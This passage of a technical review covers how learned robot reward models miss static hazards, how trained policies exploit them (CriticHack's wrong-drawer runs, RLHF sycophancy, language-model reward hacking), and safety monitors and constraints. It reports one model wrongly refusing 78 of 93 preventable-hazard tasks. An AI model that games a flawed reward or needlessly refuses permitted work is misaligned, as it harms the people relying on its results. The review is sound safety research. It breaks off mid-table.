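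The clearest example of a static hazard comes from a video of the researchers' own robot, not from the ranked runs. The instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot moved the lid to the table but knocked the bowl over. All three models gave the run high rewards, which kept rising during the collision. We can't estimate from one video how often such errors happen, but this failure is serious because avoiding the bowl was part of the instruction.

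### Training on bad behavior

Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of real failures in the training data. Artificial failures made by altering successes don't make up for the shortage, because they don't resemble a lid hitting a bowl. In ReWiND's training, for example, the target reward for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T, the fraction of the video that has elapsed. If every lid in the data misses the bowl, nothing in that target depends on the bowl.

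The researchers tested whether bad examples help by adding failures to GVL's prompt in three forms. Written descriptions made little difference. Descriptions with images of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick and place. Adding a reward for each moment of the failure raised accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The researchers got these rewards from GVL itself by sampling ten answers for a pair of runs and keeping rewards whose totals agreed with the human preference. The examples came from the evaluation's own tasks and appear to include its rated pairs, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

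One objection is that cameras miss forces and sounds, but people judge these runs well from video alone. Another is that uncertainty estimates could make a model more cautious, but a model that has seen only successes gives little basis for estimating how often it will approve a failure. A third is that formal rules need less data, but nobody has yet scaled them to everything that can go wrong in a kitchen.

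Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found much less benefit from prompting. Their version of GVL used GPT-4o and a single score for each example, and its results barely changed with any kind of failure data. Further training of Robometer worked better. Training it on failures from people guiding the arm, robot policies, human videos or simulation raised the average success of policies trained on its reward from 40% to between 60% and 73%. Ten policy runs per task improved Robometer's offline scores, but twenty left them worse than with no extra training, perhaps because training also ran longer.

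To cover a static hazard, the training failures have to involve that hazard. Missed grasps, for example, contain no information about the bowl, however many are included. The pairs from Step 2 are suitable training data if the final test uses different layouts.

### RRM-Bench-1K: 27 evaluators and four kinds of contrast

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and introduce a much larger test, RRM-Bench-1K. It contains 1,117 videos of policies running on real robots, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. People labeled when each condition of a task became true or stopped being true, and whether each camera showed enough to judge.

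Four sets of videos each separate success from something that usually accompanies it:

| Set | What it separates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The right motion from its result | Wiping with an empty gripper |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | A skillful action from a correct one | Putting a product in the wrong basket |
| Persistence/Reversal | Success from success that lasts | Shelving a book, then knocking over the shelf |
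| Visibility | What happened from what the camera shows | An object placed out of view |

The 27 evaluators are 19 specialized reward models, seven general vision-language models and a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. The main measure is whether an evaluator's score moves in the right direction from one second to the next. About 90% of the changes in the true task state are rises, so always predicting a rise gives an F1 of 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, or 0.474 on average. Half of the single-camera specialized models scored below that.

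#### Broken constraints

Of the four sets, the evaluators did worst on the broken-constraint videos, where 19 of the 26 in this comparison scored below the program that always answers "rising".

The labels also make it possible to compare mistakes. The general models lowered their scores noticeably more often than usual after a robot dropped an object or failed to release it properly, but hardly more often after it put an object in the wrong place. They caught between 4% and 35% of the 54 falls that followed a wrong placement when comparing two neighboring frames, and at most 6% when rating a whole video at once. In one video, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full completion as the robot put a product in the wrong basket. The specialized models responded more often, but none caught more than half of these falls.

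Dropping an object is recognizable as a mistake without the instruction, but placing it in the wrong basket looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the basket, which doesn't move, against the instruction.

Scores for whole executions were better. Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed executions, from the Action–Effect and constraint sets together, received a final score as high as the typical completed run's.

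| Evaluator | Failed executions scored like a success |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

Flora-Rewarder's 3% is one miss in 34 executions. By the calculation in Step 4, that leaves an upper bound of about 13% on the miss rate, even if the executions are independent. VLAC-Cut was the best specialized single-camera model at detecting falls from second to second, yet it gave half of these failures a passing score. A designer therefore has to test the reward model in its intended use, whether that is choosing among finished runs or training a policy step by step.

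#### Missing camera views

About a third of the videos show only part of the evidence needed to judge the task, and 28 show too little. For 347 of these videos, the benchmark also has a sufficient view of the same execution, so the two views differ only in the camera. For 24 of the 26 evaluators, average F1 was lower with the poorer view. RynnValue-8B and GPT-6 Luna had the largest drops, 0.129 each.

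In one successful run, the robot put a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which did not show the placement. None of the evaluators had a way to report that the outcome was unclear.

In 22 videos, nothing relevant to the task was visible. Six of the seven general models still reported progress on 55% to 99% of the changes when comparing neighboring frames, partly because the prompt forced them to choose between better and worse. When they rated whole videos, their scores stayed nearly flat, which is sensible, although the benchmark counts it as wrong.

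Extra cameras helped models with a separate input for each view. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine gained 0.07 to 0.10 in average F1, and SOLE-R1 gained 0.05. For all five, a poor main view plus the other cameras beat a good view alone. Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain is artificial, because the single-camera test filled its three inputs with copies of one image. Changing which camera came first changed many answers, so a test should use the camera arrangement the robot will have.

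### Masks are only one cause

According to their descriptions, the reward models in these two studies have no explicit input mask. The models still gave credit even though the bowl and the basket were in the picture, so masks alone can't explain the loss of static features.

| Failure | Explicit mask or built-in limit? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Riverraid agents crash when the river changes | Yes, on the policy's input | The mask hides the river |
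| Masked IRL does poorly with generated hard masks | Yes, on the reward's input | The mask drops relevant variables |
| A motion reward ignores a broken glass | Yes, in the reward formula | The sum has no term for the glass |
| Reward models approve a lid that hits a bowl | No | Few failures in training, and labels based on progress |
| Reward models approve the wrong basket | No | The score follows the action more than the instruction |
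| Reward models misjudge a hidden placement | No | The camera can't see it |

A missing view makes different states look the same, as a hard mask does, but nobody chose it as a relevance prior. Labels based on elapsed time are closer to a prior, because they encourage the model to treat anything that doesn't track time as irrelevant. Liang and colleagues looked at 131 executions in which the task went backward or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score followed elapsed time more closely than the task's true state in most of these executions.

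To test whether a mask causes the failure in a particular system, the designer can train the reward model on the same data with and without the mask, then run the same pairs on both versions. Switching the mask off in a trained model isn't a fair test, because the network never learned to use the inputs that the mask hid. If only the masked version fails, the mask is the cause. If both fail, the designer should add comparisons in which the hazard moves and retrain both. A hard mask that hides the hazard will prevent this repair from working, even if the mask didn't cause the original failure.

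## Predicting what a policy will exploit in the reward

A reward model that ignores a laptop does no damage while it only scores recordings. If 10% of the recorded runs cross the laptop, the model overrates that 10%. Training a policy on those scores changes which runs occur. The policy repeats whatever scored well, so if crossing the laptop saves time and carries no penalty, crossing becomes more common. An error rate measured before training can therefore badly understate the error rate afterwards.

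In an extreme example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a vision-language model's scores earned increasing predicted reward without ever completing the task, because the model's scores often indicated success too early. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one family of examples, that a reward error as small as slight credit for an intermediate step can make it optimal to stay at that step and never go on to the goal.

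### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when optimizing an incomplete objective must end badly. Their model makes five assumptions:

- A person values L attributes of the world, and the person's utility is continuous and rises with each of them.

- The robot's objective is also continuous. It rises with some of these attributes and ignores the others.

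- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another.

- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

- The robot keeps going until its objective reaches or approaches the highest feasible value.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

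The minimum may be tolerable, so the main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires that for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Then, for any u, optimization lowers utility to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also establishes the converse, that without compactness the guarantee fails for some incomplete objectives.

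Suppose a robot divides a budget of 10 between speed and clearance from a laptop. The person's utility is √speed + √clearance, but the robot's reward is speed alone.

| Speed | Clearance | Robot's reward | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Utility rises at first, so a short training run would look like a success. The loss stops at 3.16 because clearance can't fall below zero.

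Whether a static feature meets the assumptions depends mostly on whether the robot gains by sacrificing it. Clearance from a laptop near the shortest path meets them, because it varies continuously and giving it up saves steps. A glass on a shelf the robot can't reach doesn't, because breaking it would free no resources. Similarly, the robot can't use up a river bank, but it can give up its clearance from the bank. A glass in the robot's way is a borderline case. Utility isn't continuous in it, because the glass either stands or falls, but knocking it over saves time and the argument in the short proof still works. Most household damage is also bounded, since a glass can break only once, so "driven to its minimum" usually describes the danger better than "arbitrarily large loss".

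Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which omitting attributes from the objective is harmless. The robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and its objective must equal the person's utility with those values filled in. Any gain in the objective is then a gain in the person's utility. The attributes must stay constant in the world, so holding them constant only in the reward model's input would not satisfy the condition.

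### How training reweights behavior

The theorem assumes that optimization goes all the way. In practice, designers often keep the policy close to its starting point by maximizing

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the initial policy, π is the new one, and the KL divergence measures how far apart their distributions over runs are. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the optimum. Each run τ with reward r(τ) gets the probability

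π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting π\* turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*.

Suppose that 10% of a robot's initial runs take a hazardous shortcut, 20% succeed safely and 70% fail. The reward model can't see the hazard and prefers quick runs, so it gives shortcuts 0.9, safe successes 0.8 and failures 0.3. With β at 0.2, the weights are:

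- shortcuts: 0.1 × exp(4.5) = 9.00
- safe successes: 0.2 × exp(4) = 10.92
- failures: 0.7 × exp(1.5) = 3.14

Dividing by their sum, 23.06, gives 39%, 47% and 14%. A smaller β lets the policy pursue reward harder:

| β | Hazardous shortcuts | Safe successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 1 | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 42% | 1% |
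| 0.05 | 79% | 21% | 0% |

As β falls to 0.2, safe successes and hazardous shortcuts both become more common, because both replace failures. Someone tracking only safe successes would see them more than double. With further optimization, shortcuts start to replace safe successes too. If the reward model had recognized the hazard and scored shortcuts at 0.3, training at a β of 0.2 would have cut them from 10% to 3%.

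Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all runs, which is 0.46 here. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that agree with users' false beliefs. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They also warn that under strong optimization, a few runs with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average.

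Selecting among finished runs has a similar effect without any training. If the robot generates four runs and keeps the one with the highest reward, it keeps a shortcut whenever at least one of them takes a shortcut, which happens 34% of the time. With 16 runs, this happens 81% of the time.

The formula describes an ideal optimum in which the probability of each run can change independently, but real policies share parameters across situations. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that language models hacked the reward more when a scoring error was more universal across prompts, and that giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed this effect. The formula also can't produce behavior that the initial policy never shows, but real training can.

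### Robometer and RoboReward

Two general-purpose robot reward models have featured in the experiments so far, and their training data help explain what policies can exploit in them.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open vision-language model on more than a million robot and human videos. Given a video and an instruction, Robometer estimates progress and the probability of success at every frame. In training, it also predicts which of two videos better follows an instruction. Some pairs contrast a good run with a bad one, and others a video with a version partly played backwards. In a third type, one video shows a different task and has a target progress of zero.

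The wrong-task videos, which are meant to teach the model to use the instruction, come from across the whole dataset, so the model can often reject them from the general scene or action. For example, it can distinguish a drawer from a cup without identifying which drawer the instruction means.

When used as a training reward on a physical arm, Robometer raised a policy's success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving the maximum score for unrelated behavior, such as picking up the wrong object.

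In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a whole run from 1 to 5, using a rubric based only on the final state. Their main data source contained only successes, so they created failures by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. They then used a language model to check the labels, prompting it to ignore objects that the task doesn't need so that clutter wouldn't invalidate a label.

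These choices are reasonable for measuring task completion, but they also build a relevance prior into the labels. Under the rubric, a robot that carries a mug over a laptop and then puts it down correctly earns a 5. Part of the training set is not affected because it comes from real policy runs that people scored.

On a physical arm, training with RoboReward raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Rewards from a person raised success on the same tasks to 75% and 90%. Across three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained on it. That is encouraging, but they measured performance by task success, so the correlation can't reveal a hazard that grows with success.

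### CriticHack: success and the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack* (October 2026), the source of the drawer experiment in the first section, Luo and colleagues looked for this pattern. They labeled the robot's actions using the simulator's state, which the reward models did not receive.

In the drawer task, the robot had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. A run counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot missed that target and opened the upper drawer, which was already ajar, more than 20 mm further. In the stacking task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and stacking a decoy cube instead counted as a wrong-object failure.

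Each training run used 5,040 episodes. The table shows percentage-point changes, measured over 512 test episodes, from starting rates of 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-object failures on the drawer task.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
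| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The control in the last row used the same task, starting policy and optimizer, so the learned rewards caused the extra wrong-object failures. Robometer's published recipe has a further problem because it ends an episode as a success once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In another set of drawer runs, that rule would have ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

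The physical-arm trials mentioned in the first section had the same control. Without further training on the robot, the completion policies had wrong-object failures in 10.0% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies. Success rose from 10.8% to 20.0% with the completion reward and to 17.5% with Robometer. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear despite uncertainty about its size.

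The reweighting formula explains why successes and wrong-object failures both increased. On the initial policy's runs, Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 over all runs. Reweighting those runs to match the reward gained in training predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across eight Robometer training runs, including three repetitions, successes rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2. The formula therefore predicted the direction of both changes but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures.

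In a more restricted experiment, training reached the stage where success falls. The policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences, which determined its movements. In one training run on Robometer's reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

### A check that needs only the initial policy

Because the formula starts from the initial policy's runs, Luo and colleagues could turn it into a check before training:

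1. Run the initial policy on the evaluation tasks.

2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.

3. Score every run with the proposed reward model.

4. Compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the runs they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

The check took 120 to 512 runs. On a physical robot, a person can label that many from video.

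The comparison group depends on the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other run. In stacking, the initial policy chose a cube largely by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the target. Luo and colleagues therefore compared wrong stacks with correct stacks.

| Task and reward | Average score, wrong object | Average score, comparison group | Predicted rise? | Wrong-object rate |
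|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, other layout and starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target in first position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
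| Stacking, target in second position, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target in first position, two decoy colors, Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target in first position, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions held. The learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the true reward did in the five flagged cases, and no more in the other four. Luo and colleagues made every prediction before training except those in the first and fourth rows.

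The stacking results also show that predictions depend heavily on the comparison group. In the two Robometer cases without a predicted rise, wrong stacks scored above the average over all runs (0.34 and 0.30). The drawer rule would have flagged both cases, but training removed every wrong stack. A designer who doesn't know which behaviors replace each other can use the overall average as a cautious first screen, though it will produce some false alarms.

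The same check should work for a static hazard, although Luo and colleagues tested only wrong-object failures. Someone would label each run by whether the mug crossed the laptop. In the invented example, shortcuts average 0.9, compared with 0.46 overall, so the check would flag the reward. But the check needs enough hazardous runs. If the initial policy crosses the laptop 2% of the time, 120 runs will contain only two or three crossings. Staged crossings, built like the test pairs in the previous section, can show how the reward model would score the hazard, but not how easily the policy would find it during training.

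### Putting unnamed objects back

Once the check flags a reward, gentler training only delays the exploitation. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score that Robometer gave when the instruction named the upper drawer. This failed because Robometer didn't distinguish the drawers properly, and the resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

A small classifier trained on simulator labels did work. From the second starting policy, training on its output raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave no measurable improvement. But the classifier needs labels for every new task.

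Their label-free repair changes the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated run, the procedure restores the simulator's state at each of eight moments and moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its initial pose. It leaves the robot and the named objects where they were at that moment, renders the scene again, and scores the new frames with the same model and instruction.

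Re-rendering the frames with the decoy back in its starting place removes the credit for moving the wrong object. If the robot stacks the decoy, the new frames show no stack. In the stacking placement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, much as with the completion reward. On the physical arm, the wrong-object rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. Re-rendering the scene without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

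The repair is itself a relevance prior on the reward. It treats changes to unnamed objects as irrelevant, so it can't distinguish two runs that differ only in those changes. Unlike an ordinary object mask, it leaves the objects in the picture, so its effect depends on how the robot interacts with them.

| Event | What the re-rendered frames show |
|---|---|
| The mug passes over an unnamed laptop | The mug over the laptop |
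| The robot pushes an unnamed laptop off the desk | The laptop in its original place |
| The robot's elbow tips over an unnamed glass | The glass upright |

A reward model could still penalize the first event, if it has learned to and one of the eight frames shows it. It can't penalize the other two for the damage, because re-rendering keeps static features visible but erases the damage before the model sees it. This is a deduction from the procedure, and no measurement in *CriticHack* or its appendices tests it with a tipped, broken or fallen bystander.

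The closest measurement is how often the robot opened the upper drawer, whatever the outcome. This rate rose by 4.7 points (interval about 0.6 to 8.8) after training with the re-rendered reward, compared with 5.0 points for the completion reward and 15.7 for the original Robometer reward. The repair therefore removed most of the incentive to open the wrong drawer, but the robot still did so more often than before training. An extra open drawer is harmless, so these figures don't show how often a robot would damage something fragile.

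Re-rendering therefore doesn't meet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's harmless-omission condition, because it restores the objects only in the pictures. If knocking over a glass saves time or makes success more likely, the policy can still earn more reward by doing it.

### Why zeroing the reward for any movement failed

As an alternative, Luo and colleagues gave no reward on the drawer task if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, and kept Robometer's score otherwise. Successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 episodes. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, but other failures rose from 352 to 458.

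The limit was far too strict for a cabinet. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, another drawer moved by more than 1 mm, so only three successes kept their reward. Since Robometer's score can't exceed 1, the average reward for a success was at most 3/88, or 0.034. A run that failed without disturbing another drawer kept its whole score. The policy therefore had little incentive to succeed and some incentive to avoid the cabinet.

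The rule treated a nudge and a wide-open drawer as equally bad. Tolerances would have to differ by object, because a neighboring drawer can move a few millimeters without harm, while a full glass may spill if it tilts. A separate hazard check could apply these tolerances to the objects' actual positions, even when the task reward comes from re-rendered frames.

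## Protecting people and objects outside the reward model

Checking the objects' actual positions is one case of a more general design, in which the reward model keeps its narrow mask and scores only progress while a second channel handles hazards. That channel can be an extra penalty in training, a limit on that penalty, or a monitor that checks the robot's motion as it works. It needs to receive the unmasked scene directly, because a penalty computed from the reward model's frozen encoder would miss whatever the encoder dropped.

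### A limit instead of a price

Let the cost c be 1 when the mug crosses the laptop and 0 otherwise. The familiar way to use it is to train on r − βc, with a fixed coefficient β. The alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps reward and cost apart. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the aim is to

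maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the highest acceptable cost. Training usually solves this through

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

If λ is fixed at β, the term λd is constant and the formula reduces to the fixed penalty. Constrained training instead updates λ after each round to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size, so λ rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls when the robot is below it.

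When the laptop is masked from the mug robot's reward and is always in the way, the direct path scores 8 and the detour scores 7.2. On a second desk, the detour lowers the score by 2 points instead of 0.8.

| Rule | Trips that cross, first desk | Trips that cross, second desk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 per crossing | 0% | 100% |
| Penalty of 3 per crossing | 0% | 0% |
| Separate limit of 1 crossing per 100 trips on each desk | 1% | 1% |

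A penalty of 3 works on both desks, so a large enough penalty may be all that is needed for a hazard the robot can always avoid. However, *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties can make training noisier and the policy too cautious. Whether a penalty is large enough also depends on the other rewards available. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent may accept a collision with a reward of −100 if it expects more reward elsewhere.

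To set a penalty, the designer has to know how much progress would justify a crossing, which few people could say, whereas a limit requires a tolerable number of crossings, which the owner of the laptop can state and a tester can check. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a network that had to have half its parameters removed. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needed one. They also argue that a limit keeps people accountable, because relaxing it is a visible change, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient looks like routine tuning. Their examples come from training neural networks in general, and they accept penalties for soft preferences.

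Constraints can also cause problems because the limit applies to an average. If the robot serves both desks equally often under a shared limit of 1% of trips, the best policy never crosses on trips for the first desk and crosses on 2% of trips for the second, where crossing saves more.

The multiplier can also oscillate. With η = 0.1 and d = 0.01, each round in which the robot always crosses raises λ by 0.099, and each round in which it never crosses lowers λ by 0.001. On the first desk, λ hovers around 0.8, and the robot crosses in one round out of every hundred. The average crossing rate meets the limit, but a designer who saves the policy in that one round gets a robot that always crosses. Ramirez and colleagues found that a damped update of the multiplier reached the right solution on a test problem where no fixed penalty could.

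Neither approach helps if the training episodes lack the hazard. If the laptop is never in the way, J_c is 0 and λ never rises. An overly strict limit penalizes harmless behavior, as did the rule that zeroed the reward whenever another drawer moved by a millimeter.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that constrained training of robot policies often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. It adds a critic that estimates where the robot can still stay safe. Training maximizes reward inside that region and teaches the robot to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this cut the total safety cost by 57% on average, and task success rose by 0.13 over SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method.

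### Risk fields from a single image

A filter can also correct the robot's motion while it works, regardless of the reward used to train it. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, November 2026) presents such a filter. The filter changes neither the reward nor the policy's input. The underlying controller follows waypoints and does not account for hazards.

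1. A camera takes one color image with depth before the robot moves. A vision-language model, here GPT-4o, receives the image and the instruction.

2. The model decides whether to refuse the task outright, as it should for a metal cup in a microwave.

3. Otherwise it lists hazards as pairs of objects with a forbidden relation, such as (cup, laptop, spill, avoid above).

4. A segmentation model outlines the laptop, and the depth data turn the outline into points in space. For "avoid above", the software stretches these points upward into a pillar.

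5. Smoothing the points gives a density ρ at every location x, which the software converts into

Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ.

Here ρ_ref is the density at the pillar's surface and κ sets how far the field reaches. Γ is 1 on the surface, lower inside and higher outside. With κ = 1, Γ is 0.31 where the density is twice ρ_ref and 1.69 where it is half ρ_ref.

6. As the robot moves, the filter evaluates Γ at points on a box around the cup, takes the lowest value, and bends the path away from the pillar.

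The researchers built nine scenes. Three contain a preventable hazard, three call for refusal, and three are harmless variants, such as moving a cube instead of a cup. In simulation, they ran the preventable and harmless scenes in ten random layouts, three times each. A run counts as safe if the robot finishes without entering the hazardous region.

| Scene | Ordinary obstacle avoidance: finished | Finished safely | Risk field: finished | Finished safely |
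|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup to a spot beside a laptop | 40% | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| Opening a drawer near a plant | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Raw steak to a cutting board | 100% | 0% | 76% | 58% |
| Three harmless variants, average | 100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The paper's overall figure of 81.4% safe success includes the harmless scenes. On the three hazardous scenes, the average is 66%, compared with 3% for ordinary obstacle avoidance. In tests on a physical arm, with five runs per scene, the risk field gave five safe runs with the cup and four with the steak, while ordinary avoidance gave one with each.

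The system refused every task that called for refusal and no others, but this depended on making the model answer through a fixed set of functions. With free-form answers, the same model wrongly refused 78 of 93 runs with preventable hazards. The functions' effect on missed hazards varied across the seven models that the researchers compared. With them, GPT-4o's share of missed hazards fell from 25% to 7.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.7% to 23.6%, and three other models also missed more. For a hazard channel, a missed hazard is usually worse than a needless refusal, so a designer should measure both rates for the chosen model.

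The method builds the field from the first image and never updates it. If someone slides the laptop 30 cm to the left after that image, the pillar stays where it was. The robot then steers around empty desk and may carry the cup straight over the laptop. This follows from the method's design; Sosa Guzmán and colleagues report no trial with such a change. A single image works for a wall or a laptop that stays put for the whole episode. It works less well for undisturbed features, because the robot itself may move them. The obvious fix is to keep comparing new depth images with the first one, and to stop and rebuild the field when they differ around a listed hazard.

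### Checking a motion before the robot makes it

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) runs a new safety check on each short burst of motion. The policy proposes 16 commands at a time and contains a video model that can predict the result. A small separate network, Safe-Guard, reads the current camera views, the predicted frames, the robot's state and the proposed commands. It assigns a risk between 0 and 1 to each command and to the burst as a whole. If the highest of these risks exceeds a threshold, the robot backs off and tries again. The check adds 32 milliseconds and leaves the policy unchanged.

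Safe-Guard needs examples of hazards, which robot demonstrations rarely contain. Shan and colleagues produced 25,434 examples, 7,392 of them hazardous, by altering expert motions, executing them, and labeling what happened. The labels depend on recorded events, such as an unintended contact or a dropped object, and failing the task doesn't count as a hazard. Whether a motion causes contact depends heavily on the layout. When the researchers replayed two fixed command sequences across 80 layouts, 79 of the 160 runs made contact.

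The comparison between Safe-Guard and general vision-language models uses 300 questions. Each question shows a scene and a proposed motion and asks whether the motion would cause a hazardous event within about a second. A hundred of the motions are hazardous. Of the 200 safe ones, 101 share their images and robot state with a hazardous question and differ only in the commands, so recognizing a dangerous-looking scene isn't enough to answer correctly.

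| Hazard type | Hazardous / safe questions | Safe-Guard: hazards caught | False alarms | GPT-6.1 Sol: hazards caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded collision | 32 / 67 | 97% | 4% | 75% | 1% |
| Joint pushed to its limit | 21 / 6 | 90% | 0% | 81% | 17% |
| General motion error | 8 / 35 | 88% | 3% | 50% | 20% |
| Early release or lost support | 25 / 53 | 100% | 2% | 76% | 49% |
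| Mug striking the rack's post | 7 / 14 | 86% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Knife reaching a hand | 7 / 14 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All, with 11 unaltered motions | 100 / 200 | 95% | 3% | 71% | 25% |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest balanced accuracy of ten general models, at 73.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of hazards caught and the percentage of safe motions passed. The Safe-Guard version in the table scored 96.0%, and versions trained from scratch averaged 94.2%.

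The last two hazard types are the most informative about static features. The rack's post never moves, and seven of the ten general models missed every collision with it. In the knife questions, only the position of the person's hand changes. Seven models flagged at least 86% of the safe cuts as dangerous, so they were reacting to the knife and ignoring the hand's position. Safe-Guard got all the knife questions right, but these included only seven hazards, and by the earlier formula, seven successes are consistent with a miss rate of up to 35%.

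In 400 simulated trials on tasks from its training, Safe-Guard cut hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8%. Hazardous trials fell from 29.8% to 17.3% on four unfamiliar tasks, and from 43 of 60 runs to 6 on a physical arm with staged hazards. Safe-Guard is weaker against hazard types left out of its training. When Shan and colleagues withheld one type at a time, it caught 61% of the withheld hazards on average, and only 44% of gradual slips.

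Safe-Guard would probably classify carrying a full mug over the laptop as safe, because the motion involves no contact and no drop, and the event rules make it unsafe only if something falls. The risk field handles this case but would miss a slipping grip, so the two checks complement each other. Safe-Guard's labels already include a rule that a sharp object within 5 cm of an animal is dangerous, and a similar rule could cover open cups above electronics.

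### Seeing the wall and missing the collision

Instead of relying on geometry, a vision-language model could watch the robot. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, May 2026) tested this approach. In the paper, collision grounding means connecting what a camera shows to the robot's own body, so that a monitor can tell whether the robot is touching something or about to.

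The researchers simulated a robot sharing a home with a person and cut the episodes into clips of three moments. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had to label each clip as safe, a collision with the scene or a collision with the person. In a second task, the models had to give a warning before contact. Each task had 450 clips, split evenly between the three answers, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

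| Situation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
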